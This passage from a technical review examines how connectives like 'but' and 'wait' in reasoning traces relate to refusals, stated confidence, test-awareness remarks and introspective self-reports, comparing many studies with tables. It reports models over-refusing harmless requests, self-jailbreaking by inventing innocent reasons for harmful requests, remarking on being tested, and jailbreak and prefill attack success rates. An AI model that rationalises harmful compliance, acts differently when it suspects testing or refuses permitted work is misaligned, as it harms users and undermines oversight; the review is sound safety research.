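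This framing doesn't fully explain the scores, which ranged from 0.18 to 0.99 within the last group. On two prompts about fraud, openings about how "someone might" or "someone could" commit it scored at least 0.86, while those about "how to" commit it scored between 0.18 and 0.48.

The connective can't explain the contrast between sentences that lead to refusal and those that lead to help, because all but one of the 28 begin with "Okay, so" or "Alright, so". This "so" introduces a train of thought rather than a conclusion. Replacing it might still have an effect, but nobody has tested that.

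Similar results in R1-Qwen-7B suggest that both models learned to associate these openings with refusing or helping when they were trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. Yamaguchi and colleagues didn't test R1 or try openings from R1-Qwen-7B on R1-Llama-8B. The six prompts also come from the set where traces differed most, so the results don't show how often an opening sentence determines whether a model refuses in ordinary use.

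### What is readable before the trace begins

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning on thousands of harmful and harmless prompts, without selecting prompts where the reasoning trace mattered. For each model, they trained a simple classifier to predict refusals from only the final-layer activations at the first token of the trace.

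The classifier's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95, with harmful and harmless prompts tested separately. AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher refusal score to a randomly chosen refused prompt than to a randomly chosen answered one, so guessing would give 0.5. A classifier that saw only the first word did little or no better than guessing, so the information came from the model's processing of the prompt. This information became much easier to read in the last few positions before the trace.

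The AUROC alone can't show that whether the model will refuse is fixed before it starts to reason, because the classifier compares different prompts. If two traces for the same prompt begin with the same word, their activations at that word are the same, so the classifier gives both traces the same score even if only one ends in refusal.

Suppose a model always refuses 30% of prompts, always answers another 30%, and refuses the remaining 40% half the time, depending on the trace. A classifier given each prompt's exact refusal rate would rank a refused prompt above an answered one unless both came from that 40%. This happens in 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of pairs, and guessing gets half of those right. The AUROC would be 0.92, even though the trace determined the outcome for 40% of prompts.

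Some of the early signal may also be recognition of danger and not yet a refusal. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) put a medical model's internal states into words. While the model was reading the 14 unsafe requests it later refused, safety concerns appeared in 11 cases and refusal language in only 5. Once it was writing, refusal language appeared in all 14. Six other requests raised the same concerns, but the model answered them. The sample is small, and recognition of harm can't fully explain the classifier's success, because the classifier also separated refused from answered requests when all of them were harmful.

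Ri and colleagues tested the role of the trace more directly by cutting it short. They generated eight traces per prompt, cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its length, and drew eight final replies from each cut and from the full trace. If q is the share of replies that refuse, their measure of disagreement is

4q(1 − q),

which is 0 when all the replies agree and 1 when they split evenly. The average was below 0.2 in every model after only the first fifth of the trace, and it fell further at later cuts.

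The outcome therefore usually looks settled early, but an average of 0.2 could also mean that a fifth of the shortened traces were evenly split and the rest were fully settled. The measure doesn't compare one cut with the next, either. A trace that led to eight refusals at the first cut and eight helpful replies at the end would score 0 both times, even though the outcome reversed.

Turning reasoning off gives a rough check on this. Ri and colleagues drew 32 replies to each prompt with reasoning and 32 without, and compared the majority outcomes. In every model, at least 70% of prompts kept the same majority outcome, and in some cases 97% did. For most prompts, then, no word in the trace could have changed the majority outcome. Reasoning did change it for the rest, but it didn't make any model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

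Overall refusal rates can hide such changes, because a model may become more likely to refuse some prompts and less likely to refuse others. Li and colleagues found that turning on reasoning changed the refusal rate on harmful requests by at most 1.5 percentage points in four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. In one of them, Qwen3-32B, the share of refusals that gave no reason fell from 18.3% to 8.9%, so reasoning affected the wording of refusals more than their number.

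### Why the two sets of results fit together

Yamaguchi and colleagues emphasise that the reasoning trace influences refusal, but Ri and colleagues emphasise that it rarely does. They disagree largely because they chose different prompts. The sentence-by-sentence tests used prompts where different traces lead to different outcomes, while the classifier and stance tests pooled all kinds of prompts.

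Results for GPT-OSS-20B, which appears in both studies, show how both findings can be true. Its standard deviation across replies to the same prompt averages 0.045, as it would if replies split evenly on 9% of prompts and agreed completely on the rest. The trace can almost fully determine whether the model refuses on those few prompts and still have little effect on the overall refusal rate. The same calculation for R1-Llama-8B gives 42%, so the prompt alone determines much less in that model. Ri and colleagues also found a strong early signal in R1-Llama-8B, which is consistent with its opening sentence often determining whether it refuses when the prompt does not.

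Both studies therefore suggest that the outcome is usually settled early, either by the prompt or by the start of the trace, so a "but" halfway through will often come too late to change it. The main exception is GPT-OSS-20B's gradual change on the selected prompts.

### Changes of stance in the trace

A reasoning trace can clearly change direction while the likely reply stays the same. To measure how often this happens, Ri and colleagues sampled 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts and generated four traces for each. Three language models labelled every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral, and the researchers used the majority label. They defined a change of stance as a move from one leaning to the other.

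For each change, the researchers drew 100 final replies from the trace as it stood before the change and another 100 from the end of the passage with the new stance. Let q₁ and q₂ be the refusal rates before and after. The effect in the stated direction is

q₂ − q₁ for a turn towards refusal, and q₁ − q₂ for a turn towards compliance.

If a model writes that a request seems dangerous and the refusal rate rises from 30% to 70%, the effect is 40 percentage points. If the rate falls, the effect is negative.

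Only 15% to 34% of traces contained a change of stance, depending on the model. Between 71% and 92% of these changes had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate. Of the changes that had a significant effect, 87% to 98% moved the refusal rate in the stated direction.

| Model | Changes of stance per trace | Changes with a significant effect per trace | Share with an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
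| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 | 8% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 0.19 | 13% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 | 0.09 | 28% |

Qwen3-8B changed stance almost four times as often as GPT-OSS-20B, but changes that had an effect were about equally common in both. At most a third of Qwen3-8B's traces contained any change, so the traces that did must have averaged at least three or four changes each. Frequent changes of stance are evidently weak evidence that a trace's outcome is still open.

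About three-quarters of all changes occurred when at least 95% of replies already agreed. The test can detect fairly small shifts from such a one-sided starting point, which makes the lack of effect easier to believe. It is less sensitive when replies are more evenly split. With 100 replies in each condition, it would usually miss a rise in refusals from 50% to 60%.

Labelling errors could also inflate the number of stance changes that have no effect. In a check of 436 traces, all three labelling models agreed on only 64.4% of sentences, although they gave three different labels to 1.3%. If the majority label is wrong for one sentence, the data may show a change of stance that never happened.

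Changing the content of a reasoning trace can affect the model's response. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) examined sentences in which a model invents an innocent reason for a harmful request, such as that the user might be a student doing research. Models often wrote these sentences after recognising that the request was harmful. In 102 cases from s1.1-7B, a small model trained on science and puzzle traces, Yong and Bach regenerated the sentence until it contained no such reason, leaving the earlier text unchanged.

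The original sentences moved the model's activations towards compliance by an average of 3.1 on the researchers' scale, compared with −0.2 for the replacements. A measure of how harmful the request seemed to the model fell by 2.9 after the originals and hardly changed after the replacements. This is good evidence that a single sentence can affect the model's internal state. But the comparison didn't measure how many replies changed, and the replacements differed in content as well as connectives.

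One of their traces shows why counting "but" would reveal little about refusals. The model writes "But wait" before noting that the request may be illegal. In the next sentence, it uses "but maybe" to introduce an educational excuse for helping. Later it writes "But I need to be careful", yet goes on to help. Each "but" marks a turn, but the direction depends on the surrounding text.

### Labelling changes of stance by their opening word

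Neither Yamaguchi and colleagues nor Ri and colleagues isolated the effect of connectives. Labelling each change of stance by its opening word would show whether changes that open with "but" or "however" affect the outcome more often than others.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) ran a similar analysis on mathematics and science questions in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. They cut traces after each sentence, asked the model for an answer, and found the sentence that raised its confidence most. The answer was usually settled after that sentence. They then counted sentences with a word such as "wait", "but" or "check" among the first three words. These words were about as common after the answer had settled as before, and no word became more common in all three models tested or less common in all three.

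Much of the necessary data on refusals already exists. Ri and colleagues generated 2,000 traces per model for their stance analysis. At the rates in the table, each model changed stance 640 to 2,860 times, and 180 to 380 of those changes had a significant effect. Researchers could sort the changes by whether they open with a contrastive connective, a causal connective, "wait" or none of these.

To isolate the effect of the opening word, researchers would have to compare changes made at similar refusal rates. Suppose 40% of changes have an effect while the outcome is still open and 5% do once it has settled, whatever the opening word. If half of the changes that open with "but" occur while the outcome is open, 22.5% of them will have an effect. If only a tenth of the other changes occur while it is open, 8.5% of those will. "But" would then seem almost three times as influential only because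 it tends to occur earlier.

If a difference remains, people who monitor traces would have reason to watch for "but", though the content after the word might cause the shift. To test the word itself, an experimenter could swap the connective in the trace, as proposed for replies, and let the model finish both the trace and the reply.

The experimenter should also analyse turns towards refusal and turns towards compliance separately, because opposite effects would cancel out in an average. GPT-OSS-20B on borderline prompts would be a good place to start, because it could often still either refuse or comply well into the trace.

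## Connectives and what models say about themselves

A request to kill a frozen computer process is harmless however the model replies, so researchers can judge whether a refusal was a mistake. Some self-reports are harder to check than others. Researchers can compare a model's stated confidence with its accuracy, and they can check whether its remark about being tested is true. But they usually have nothing to compare with a claim about an inner state, unless they created that state themselves.

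### Connectives and stated confidence

Besides comparing correct and incorrect traces, Hwang and colleagues compared the probabilities of words such as "therefore" and "but" with the model's own confidence. They asked each model to solve a problem and then choose one of ten labels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". For each trace, they added up the probabilities of the words linked to correct answers and subtracted those of the words linked to wrong answers. The resulting gap rose with confidence, and the correlations look extraordinary:

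| Model | Stated confidence, Pearson | Stated confidence, Spearman | Average log probability of the trace, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-32B | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| s1.1-32B | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| s1-32B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.53 |

The first two columns almost certainly rest on five or six data points per model. Hwang and colleagues used 230 questions and don't state how many points they correlated, but the Spearman coefficients give it away. If d is the difference between an item's two ranks and there are n items without ties, then

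ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n(n² − 1)].

QwQ-32B's unrounded coefficient of 0.8286 fits six data points with squared rank differences that sum to 6, and s1-32B's 0.9 fits five points with a sum of 2. The reported significance levels also fit these sample sizes and rule out much larger ones. Each point is probably the average for one confidence label, with some labels never used.

Averaging can turn a weak correlation into a strong one. Suppose the correlation across single traces is 0.3, so confidence accounts for 9% of the variance in the gap. With five labels and 46 traces per label, averaging within each label divides the other 91% by 46, which raises the expected correlation to about √(0.09 / (0.09 + 0.91/46)), or 0.9. The coefficients are therefore weak evidence of how well connectives predict the confidence a model will state on a single question.

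The last column uses a different measure of confidence, and its correlations are lower. Some agreement in that column is unsurprising, because both quantities come from the model's token probabilities. Differences in difficulty could produce all of these correlations, as with right and wrong answers. The word lists also include "I", "the" and "first", so the gap measures more than connectives.

### Changing confidence inside the model

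In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) used steering to go beyond correlation. They studied "answer proposals", sentences where a model reaches an answer and could plausibly stop. In three 32-billion-parameter models, a correction marker such as "Wait" or "But" followed at least half of the proposals in the middle of a trace, but only about 2% of the final ones.

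After each proposal, they added a sentence asking for the model's confidence from 0 to 9 and computed the expected digit. To get a "confidence direction", they subtracted the average activations for low-confidence proposals from those for high-confidence ones. They got a second direction, for stopping, by comparing final proposals with earlier ones. Each cell below gives the effect of adding the direction, followed by the effect of subtracting it.

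| Model | Direction | Probability of a correction marker | Stated confidence, 0 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Confidence | −22 / +36 points | +1.2 / −3.5 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Stopping | −30 / +26 points | +0.6 / −0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | Confidence | −22 / +42 points | +1.0 / −3.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | Stopping | −24 / +40 points | +0.6 / −0.6 |
| R1-32B | Confidence | −34 / +40 points | +0.9 / −5.2 |
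| R1-32B | Stopping | −38 / +43 points | +0.3 / −0.3 |

The researchers derived the confidence direction from answers to a question about confidence, yet it changed the probability of a correction marker about as much as the stopping direction did. The stopping direction barely changed stated confidence. So lowering a model's internal confidence makes "But" more likely, though "But" can also become more likely while the model's stated confidence hardly changes.

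Cheng and colleagues point out that steering may exaggerate what happens in ordinary use. Without steering, stated confidence correlated only weakly with whether the model stopped, at 0.15 across all proposals and 0.22 within a trace. The highest possible values were just under 0.6, because most proposals aren't final. Some traces end with a remark about how much time has passed, followed by an answer the model has expressed no confidence in.

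When the researchers replaced a final proposal with a hedged version containing the same answer, the probability of a correction marker rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. A neutral replacement raised it by 9.5 points in Qwen3-32B, so most of the effect in that model came from the hedge. Confident wording in the middle of a trace changed the probability by only +1 to −6 points. The researchers always asked the model for its confidence before it wrote the next word, so the experiment can't show whether writing "But" lowers the confidence a model then states.

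### Monitors that count signs of doubt

If doubt shows up in a model's wording, a monitor could estimate it by counting words, without access to the model's internals. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, score a reasoning trace as

hedge-to-verify ratio = hedges / (checking words + 1).

A trace with six hedges, such as "maybe" or "perhaps", and two checking words, such as "verify", scores 2. The same trace with five checking words scores 1, because more checking is assumed to resolve more of the doubts. The ten starting words for each list include no connectives, but the method then adds phrases from each model's own traces.

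Across seven models and 5,455 answers to mostly multiple-choice questions, the 25.4% of traces without a hedge were right 96.1% of the time, so a missing hedge is good evidence of a correct answer. Overall accuracy was about 80%, which implies that traces with at least one hedge were still right about 75% of the time, so a hedge is weak evidence of a wrong answer. The ratio's AUROC was 0.75, the same as for stated confidence, and combining the two raised it to 0.79.

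The share of traces without hedges ranged from 0.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 53.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For both models, the monitor saw only a summary of the reasoning, so some of this difference may come from how the summaries were written. Pandey and colleagues also warn that a prompt could suppress hedges or add empty phrases about checking, and they didn't test this.

Doubt is harder to detect in final answers than in reasoning traces. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, and hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. Models may express doubts in the trace and then omit them from the answer, but the two studies also used different questions, which could explain the difference.

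*TrigReason* (2026), which pairs a small reasoning model with a large one, uses a list closer to correction markers. It searches the small model's trace for phrases that indicate hesitation, self-doubt or backtracking. The researchers drew the list from 960 traces by two small models on one mathematics competition and kept only phrases that consistently conveyed hesitation in context.

Counts of "wait" aren't comparable between models, because how often a model writes the word depends on its training. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Olmo-3-7B-Think and openPangu-Embedded-7B scored 91.0% and 91.8% on the same mathematics test. Olmo wrote "wait" 4.52 times per 1,000 tokens and openPangu wrote it 1.41 times, so a threshold based on one model's rate would be wrong for the other.

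Many correction markers also come too late to affect the answer. Between 84% and 89% of the traces that Cheng and colleagues studied contained only one distinct answer, which the models proposed about five to nine times on average. Scalena and colleagues also found that models often hedged after the answer had settled, and that this later text had little influence. When they altered 20% of the numbers after that point, GPT-OSS-20B kept its answer in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when they altered numbers before it. A monitor should probably give less weight to markers near the end of a trace, although it would first need a way to tell when the answer has settled.

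### Remarks about being tested

When a model says in its reasoning trace that it suspects it is being tested, the remark often follows "Wait, but" or "However". Some researchers search for these phrases to find such remarks and edit them out. The phrases also introduce many other kinds of objection, so searching for them alone would be a poor way to detect the remarks. No known experiment changes only the connective at this point in the trace. If an odd detail in the prompt has already made the remark likely, the model could easily introduce it with "also" instead.

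### Wording and claims about inner states

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) created the inner state himself, so that he could check the model's report against it. He computed a pattern of activations for a word such as "bread", added it to a Claude model's activations, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. He counted a report as introspection only if it was accurate, depended on the state it described, and couldn't have been inferred from the model's own earlier output. The report also had to reflect some internal recognition of the state, beyond an impulse to write "bread".

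At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Adding the same patterns while asking unrelated questions didn't produce more "yes" answers, so the injections weren't simply making the model agreeable.

Lindsey also varied the question. One version invited the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it could mention the word without claiming a detection. The rate was almost unchanged, at 18%. Another version asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual. The model then said yes much more often, in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one, but only 2 of the 50 injected trials suggested any awareness of the concept.

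In a third experiment, Lindsey gave the model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and prefilled the reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether it meant to say that, the model normally called it an accident. If he had added the pattern for "bread" before the prefilled reply, the model more often called it intentional. Adding the pattern after the reply had no such effect. The text was identical each time, so the difference must have come from the earlier activations.

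Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, varied the instructions instead. They told seven models to "focus on any focus itself" and keep feeding output back into input, then asked what the direct subjective experience was, if any. Another language model judged whether each reply described an experience. Each condition had 50 trials.

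| Task before the question | Claude 4 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Generate ideas about consciousness | 22% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Write Roman history | 82% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Focus on focus | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 66% |

In a further test, rates stayed high across five phrasings of the instruction, with 20 trials of each, so the effect doesn't depend on one exact wording. But the original instruction also tells the model to avoid abstract, third-person explanations, and the other phrasings contain similar rules. The usual denial is that kind of explanation of what AI models are, so the instruction may work partly by ruling it out.

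Berg and colleagues doubt that the models were role-playing. When they suppressed features associated with deception and role-play in Llama 3.3 70B, the model said it was conscious in 96% of trials, compared with 16% when they strengthened those features. They argue that role-play should have produced the opposite pattern. They also acknowledge that a model could imitate human self-descriptions without representing this internally as role-play, in which case suppressing the features wouldn't prevent it. I think that is the more serious problem.

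None of these experiments varied a connective alone. In the closest test, Lindsey replaced an instruction to think about a word with a statement that the model would be rewarded if it thought about the word. The two prompts had very similar effects on the model's activations, but they differed in more than the connective, and the test didn't measure a self-report.

### Two readings of a report that reverses after "but"

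A model might write, "I don't notice anything unusual, but there is a faint sense of the sea." One interpretation is that a state was there all along, the first clause left it out, and "but" allowed the model to report it. The other is that "but" after a denial calls for something that goes against it, so the model supplied that, as it would in a story.

Lindsey gives an example of a reversal after "wait" that fits neither reading well. When a pattern for "amphitheaters" was added in a late layer, the model denied detecting anything, then wrote that its state felt like "my typical amphitheaters". It continued "wait, that's odd" and reported an injected thought about amphitheaters. By then the word was already in the text, so the model could have inferred the injection by reading its own output.

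For confidence, there is some evidence for both readings. The confidence direction affects the probability of "But" before the model writes it, which supports the first. Replacing a plain answer with a hedged one also makes a reversal more likely, which shows that wording alone can have this effect.

Combining Lindsey's injections with a connective swap would separate the readings for inner states. An experimenter would take denials that the model wrote itself, with and without an injection, and continue each one many times from "but" and from "so". The injection should stop before the connective, because otherwise it could put the concept directly into the new clause. Let B be the share of continuations that report an injected thought after "but", and S the share after "so". The quantity of interest is

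(B − S with an injection) − (B − S without one).

These invented figures show what each reading predicts:

| Reading | No injection, "so" / "but" | Injection, "so" / "but" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "But" lets a hidden state through | 1% / 3% | 5% / 40% | 33 points |
| "But" calls for an opposite clause | 1% / 40% | 5% / 44% | 0 points |

A real result could easily fall in between. The experimenter would also need the resampling baseline described for refusals, and would need to test a near-synonym such as "however" to check whether the effect comes from the discourse relation rather than the particular word.

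A large difference could also arise because the injected concept lingers in the earlier activations and fills whatever clause comes next, without the model having registered it as a thought. To test for this, the experimenter could use the same injection before an unrelated sentence, such as "The room looked ordinary, but". If "bread" appeared there just as often, naming it in a self-report would be poor evidence of introspection. The continuation should therefore count as a detection only if it reports an injected thought before it names the concept.

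This design works because the experimenter knows which state is present. Nobody knows this when a model writes "I'm not conscious, but something here feels like curiosity." Replacing "but" with another connective could show that the word leads the model to write the second clause, but it could not show whether either clause is true.

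## Training refusals that do not hang on one word

Whether a model refuses shouldn't depend on which of two near-synonyms a user types. But a model shouldn't ignore connectives either, because some of them change what the user is asking for. Robustness to connectives therefore has two parts:

- When a near-synonym replaces a connective, the model's behaviour should stay the same.
- When the new connective changes what the user is asking, the behaviour should change to match.

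A model should refuse the request "Tell me how to mix these two cleaners, because they give off a toxic gas," and it should still refuse if "since" replaces "because". If "unless" replaces "because", the user wants to avoid the gas, so the model should warn against mixing the cleaners instead of refusing.

No known study has trained a model to meet both requirements. Existing methods target related weaknesses, such as refusals that depend on the first few words of the reply or on an alarming word in the request.

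### Refusals that hold later in the reply

Ordinary safety training mostly affects the start of a reply. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, tried to deepen the effect by ordering the training examples from easy to hard. They used direct preference optimization on pairs of safe and unsafe responses. To score a pair, they took the untrained model's own answer to the request and calculated

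m = similarity(own answer, safe response) − similarity(own answer, unsafe response).

A high m means the pair is easy. They split the sorted pairs into three stages and gradually introduced the harder pairs in each stage. The loss measures change against a reference model, which they replaced between stages with the latest version of the model being trained.

The experiments started from versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B with their safety training removed. On three tests, these models gave harmful responses 23.5% of the time after ordinary preference training and 9.9% after the curriculum. The average success rate of five jailbreak attacks fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. For attacks that prefilled Qwen3-8B's reply with harmful text, the rate fell from 60.0% to 23.5%. The models still refused almost none of the harmless requests in XSTest.

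To see how deep the change went, Kumar and colleagues measured, at each token of an unsafe response,

δ = log(probability before safety training) − log(probability after it).

The average δ between positions 20 and 100 was 3.3 after ordinary training and 9.0 after the curriculum. If the logarithms are natural, a typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely after ordinary training and about 8,100 times less likely after the curriculum.

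That is a large difference, but making unsafe text unlikely doesn't necessarily make a refusal likely. A judge that checks only for harm would also pass a garbled reply, and the researchers cut Yi's training short because longer training slightly degraded its text. The gains were also much smaller on the original releases of the three models, which already gave few harmful responses.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, looked for tokens that safety training had left unfinished. They compared a safety-trained model with its base model and picked out tokens that the base model still favoured. On harmful requests these were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. At each position in a harmful response, their method takes the 100 tokens with the largest gap and adds a penalty proportional to the sum of their squared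 scores. The model also learns from a "teacher" whose score for each token is

1.2 × (score in the safety-trained model) − 0.2 × (score in the base model).

A token that scores 2 in the safety-trained model and 4 in the base model scores 1.6 in the teacher, which is even further from the base model's score.

| Model | Prefill attacks that succeed, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 23.0% | 0.5% |
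| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

I suspect much of the effect comes from the teacher. Squaring a score pulls it towards zero, which lowers a positive score but raises a negative one. Scores on five general benchmarks changed by at most 1.2 points, though those benchmarks can't reveal over-refusal.

Bach and colleagues also suggest that their method improves deliberation, because Qwen3-8B reasoned explicitly about safety in 60.2% of its replies to the attack after training, up from 37.8% before. But their counts give little evidence that this reasoning made the replies safer. After training, 85% of the replies with it were safe, compared with 82% of those without it.

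### Flawed openings that the model must correct

A model can also practise recovering from a bad start. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-S*, trained two 14-billion-parameter reasoning models in repeated rounds:

1. Give the model a request along with safety rules and general rules about being helpful.
2. Prefill its trace with flawed reasoning, taken from what the original model wrote for that request without the rules, and let it continue.
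3. If the reply is unsafe, try again with a hint that the request is harmful and the opening may be flawed.
4. Keep the traces that end in a correct refusal or a proper answer, and fine-tune the original model on them.
5. Use the resulting model to write the traces for the next round.

The loss skips the flawed opening, so the model learns to correct such text without learning to write it.

After two rounds, the share of safe replies across six jailbreak tests rose from 21.9% to 93.6% for a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, and from 20.8% to 95.8% for Qwen3-14B. The 95.8% is the average of the six separate scores, but the paper's main table gives the average as 94.2%. Most of the gain came from reasoning about the rules, since fine-tuning on rule-guided traces without the flawed openings, hints or repeated rounds raised the shares to 81.1% and 87.4% respectively.

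The finished models refused 11.6% and 14.1% of harmless requests on two over-refusal tests. Without the general rules, the rates were 15.9% and 18.7%, and safety hardly changed.

The flawed openings in STAR-S lean towards compliance, so the model practises switching only from compliance to refusal. It might learn to reject whatever reasoning came before. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) avoids this by using reinforcement learning on traces that start with unsafe reasoning for harmful requests and over-cautious reasoning for harmless ones. The model earns a high reward only if it overrides that reasoning.

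Either method could use openings that end in different connectives. If a model recovers from a flawed passage followed by "but" and not from the same passage followed by "so", it has learned to continue from "but" more than to spot the flaw. Nobody has reported this test.

### Checks during generation

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to check a reply while the model is writing it, without changing the model's parameters. At intervals, perhaps every 100 tokens, the software copies the conversation and inserts into the copy the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. Safety training usually places refusals straight after that marker, so inserting it again can bring out a refusal even deep inside a harmful reply.

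In the "rethinking" version, the model writes up to 20 tokens after the marker. If they contain a refusal, the software returns it and ends the reply, and otherwise it discards the copy and carries on. In the "linear probe" version, a simple classifier reads the activations at the marker and stops the reply if they indicate harm. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, with ranges across four sets of harmful requests:

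| Method | Refuses after 500 tokens of harmful text | Flags or refuses harmless XSTest requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% | 14.0% |
| Training on refusals placed mid-reply | 47.0–61.3% | 12.8% |
| Rethinking | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |

The last two figures on the right can't include the model's own refusals, because a check that blocks replies can't undo a refusal. Users would still encounter the original 14.0% refusal rate.

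Each probe check takes about 25 milliseconds, while a separate safety model takes nearly 500 milliseconds to read a 10,000-token reply. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, the probe still caught over 99% of harmful replies that began with 100 prefilled tokens. The rate for the model trained on mid-reply refusals fell from about 90% to 10% after 50 steps.

This approach should make single words in a reply matter less. If a "however" leads the reply into harmful content, the next check has a good chance of catching it, although some harmful text may reach the user first. The approach doesn't help when the model refuses a harmless request because of how the request is worded.

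### Reasons without a stock refusal

Over-refusal needs a different remedy, and the best evidence for one comes from *Refuse without Refusal*. Kim and Kim tried moving the refusal sentence, and also tried removing it from the training responses and keeping only the reasons.

| Training responses to harmful requests | Llama-3.1-8B: harmless / harmful requests answered | Mistral-7B: harmless / harmful requests answered |
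|---|---|---|
| Refusal, then reasons | 39% / 2% | 49% / 0–1% |
| Refusal only | 48% / 2–3% | 56% / 1–5% |
| Reasons only | 71% / 2–6% | 75% / 4–6% |
| Reasons only, naming the requested action | 80% / 4–5% | 83% / 6–8% |

The harmless requests are from XSTest, and the ranges cover two sets of harmful requests. Dropping the refusal sentence made the models answer many more harmless requests, but also a few more harmful ones, especially in Mistral's case.

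Using a stock phrase seems to matter more than what the phrase says. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before the reasons, Llama answered only 44% of the harmless requests, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. With fifteen differently worded refusals, it answered 55%, which was better than with a single refusal but worse than with reasons alone. Replacing "but" with "yet" in "I'm sorry, but I can't" would therefore probably achieve nothing, because the model would learn the new phrase instead.

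Another of their experiments shows how a refusal can come to depend on a single word in the request. They trained five models, each on the reasons-only data with a refusal sentence added to the roughly 51 responses whose requests contained a different chosen word, such as "kill". They then tested each model on 50 harmless requests for each of the five words.

| Word | Harmless requests answered when that word had the refusal sentence | Average when another word had it |
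|---|---|---|
| Drug | 70% | 83% |
| Kill | 76% | 82.5% |
| Money | 36% | 42% |
| Steal | 52% | 65.5% |
| Shoot | 72% | 88.5% |

The average drop is 11 percentage points. Some of the drops are only three or four requests out of 50, but all five results are drops. The second column is the fairer comparison, since answers to "money" requests fell from 60% to 42% even when the refusal sentence belonged to another word.

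All five are content words. Someone could run the same experiment with "but", adding the refusal sentence only when a harmful request contains that word. If the model then refused harmless requests containing "but" more often, this would show that training data can tie refusal to a connective, though not that it has done so in released models.

A response made only of reasons may never plainly decline the request. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *THINK BEFORE REFUSAL*, kept a standard refusal but trained models to write their reasons first. When trained with reasons written by GPT-4, Llama-2-70B answered 96% of the harmless XSTest requests, compared with 64% after training on refusals alone. It still answered no more than 1% of harmful requests. The results for 15 base models pointed the same way, so a clear refusal need not cause much over-refusal if it comes after the reasons.

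### Nine other interventions compared

Many of these results come from researchers testing their own methods, often on fairly easy requests. Ri and colleagues compared nine other methods on harder requests. Three insert text into the reasoning trace. SafePath adds a short safety reminder at the start, PSR adds regular prompts to reflect, and SafeRemind adds reminders where entropy suggests the model is settling on a decision. The other six train the model on reasoning about safety.

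Each cell gives the share of harmful requests answered, then the share of harmless requests refused, so lower is better for both.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% / 6.0% | 47.3% / 38.5% | 26.5% / 44.9% |
| PSR (inserted text) | 86.9% / 6.1% | 32.7% / 70.6% | 29.8% / 42.7% |
| SafeRemind (inserted text) | 80.8% / 11.0% | 33.3% / 70.4% | 21.3% / 49.2% |
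| SafePath (inserted text) | 68.2% / 13.5% | 31.9% / 71.9% | 22.5% / 48.8% |
| STAR-1 (training) | 41.0% / 45.5% | 35.8% / 45.3% | 71.7% / 14.8% |
| SafeKey (training) | 56.3% / 28.0% | 52.7% / 33.5% | 71.0% / 19.4% |
| R1-ACT (training) | 57.0% / 37.8% | 53.5% / 39.2% | 54.6% / 46.7% |
| ThinkSafe (training) | 30.9% / 44.6% | 40.8% / 40.8% | 18.8% / 52.3% |
| RAPO (training) | 34.7% / 35.0% | 55.4% / 53.4% | 44.0% / 67.5% |
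| STAIR (training) | 53.8% / 45.3% | 47.5% / 38.8% | 26.4% / 68.6% |

No method reduced both errors in any of these models or in Olmo-3-7B-Think. In Olmo, the inserted text cut harmful compliance from 70.6% to 30.7–38.0% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 21.2% to 43.5–49.1%.

Ri and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly reduce one error by increasing the other. This holds for most of the table, but a model can also get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones while refusing more of both. The sensitivity measure d′, used earlier for "wait" after planted errors, can separate these two effects if refusals of harmful requests count as hits and refusals of harmless ones as false alarms.

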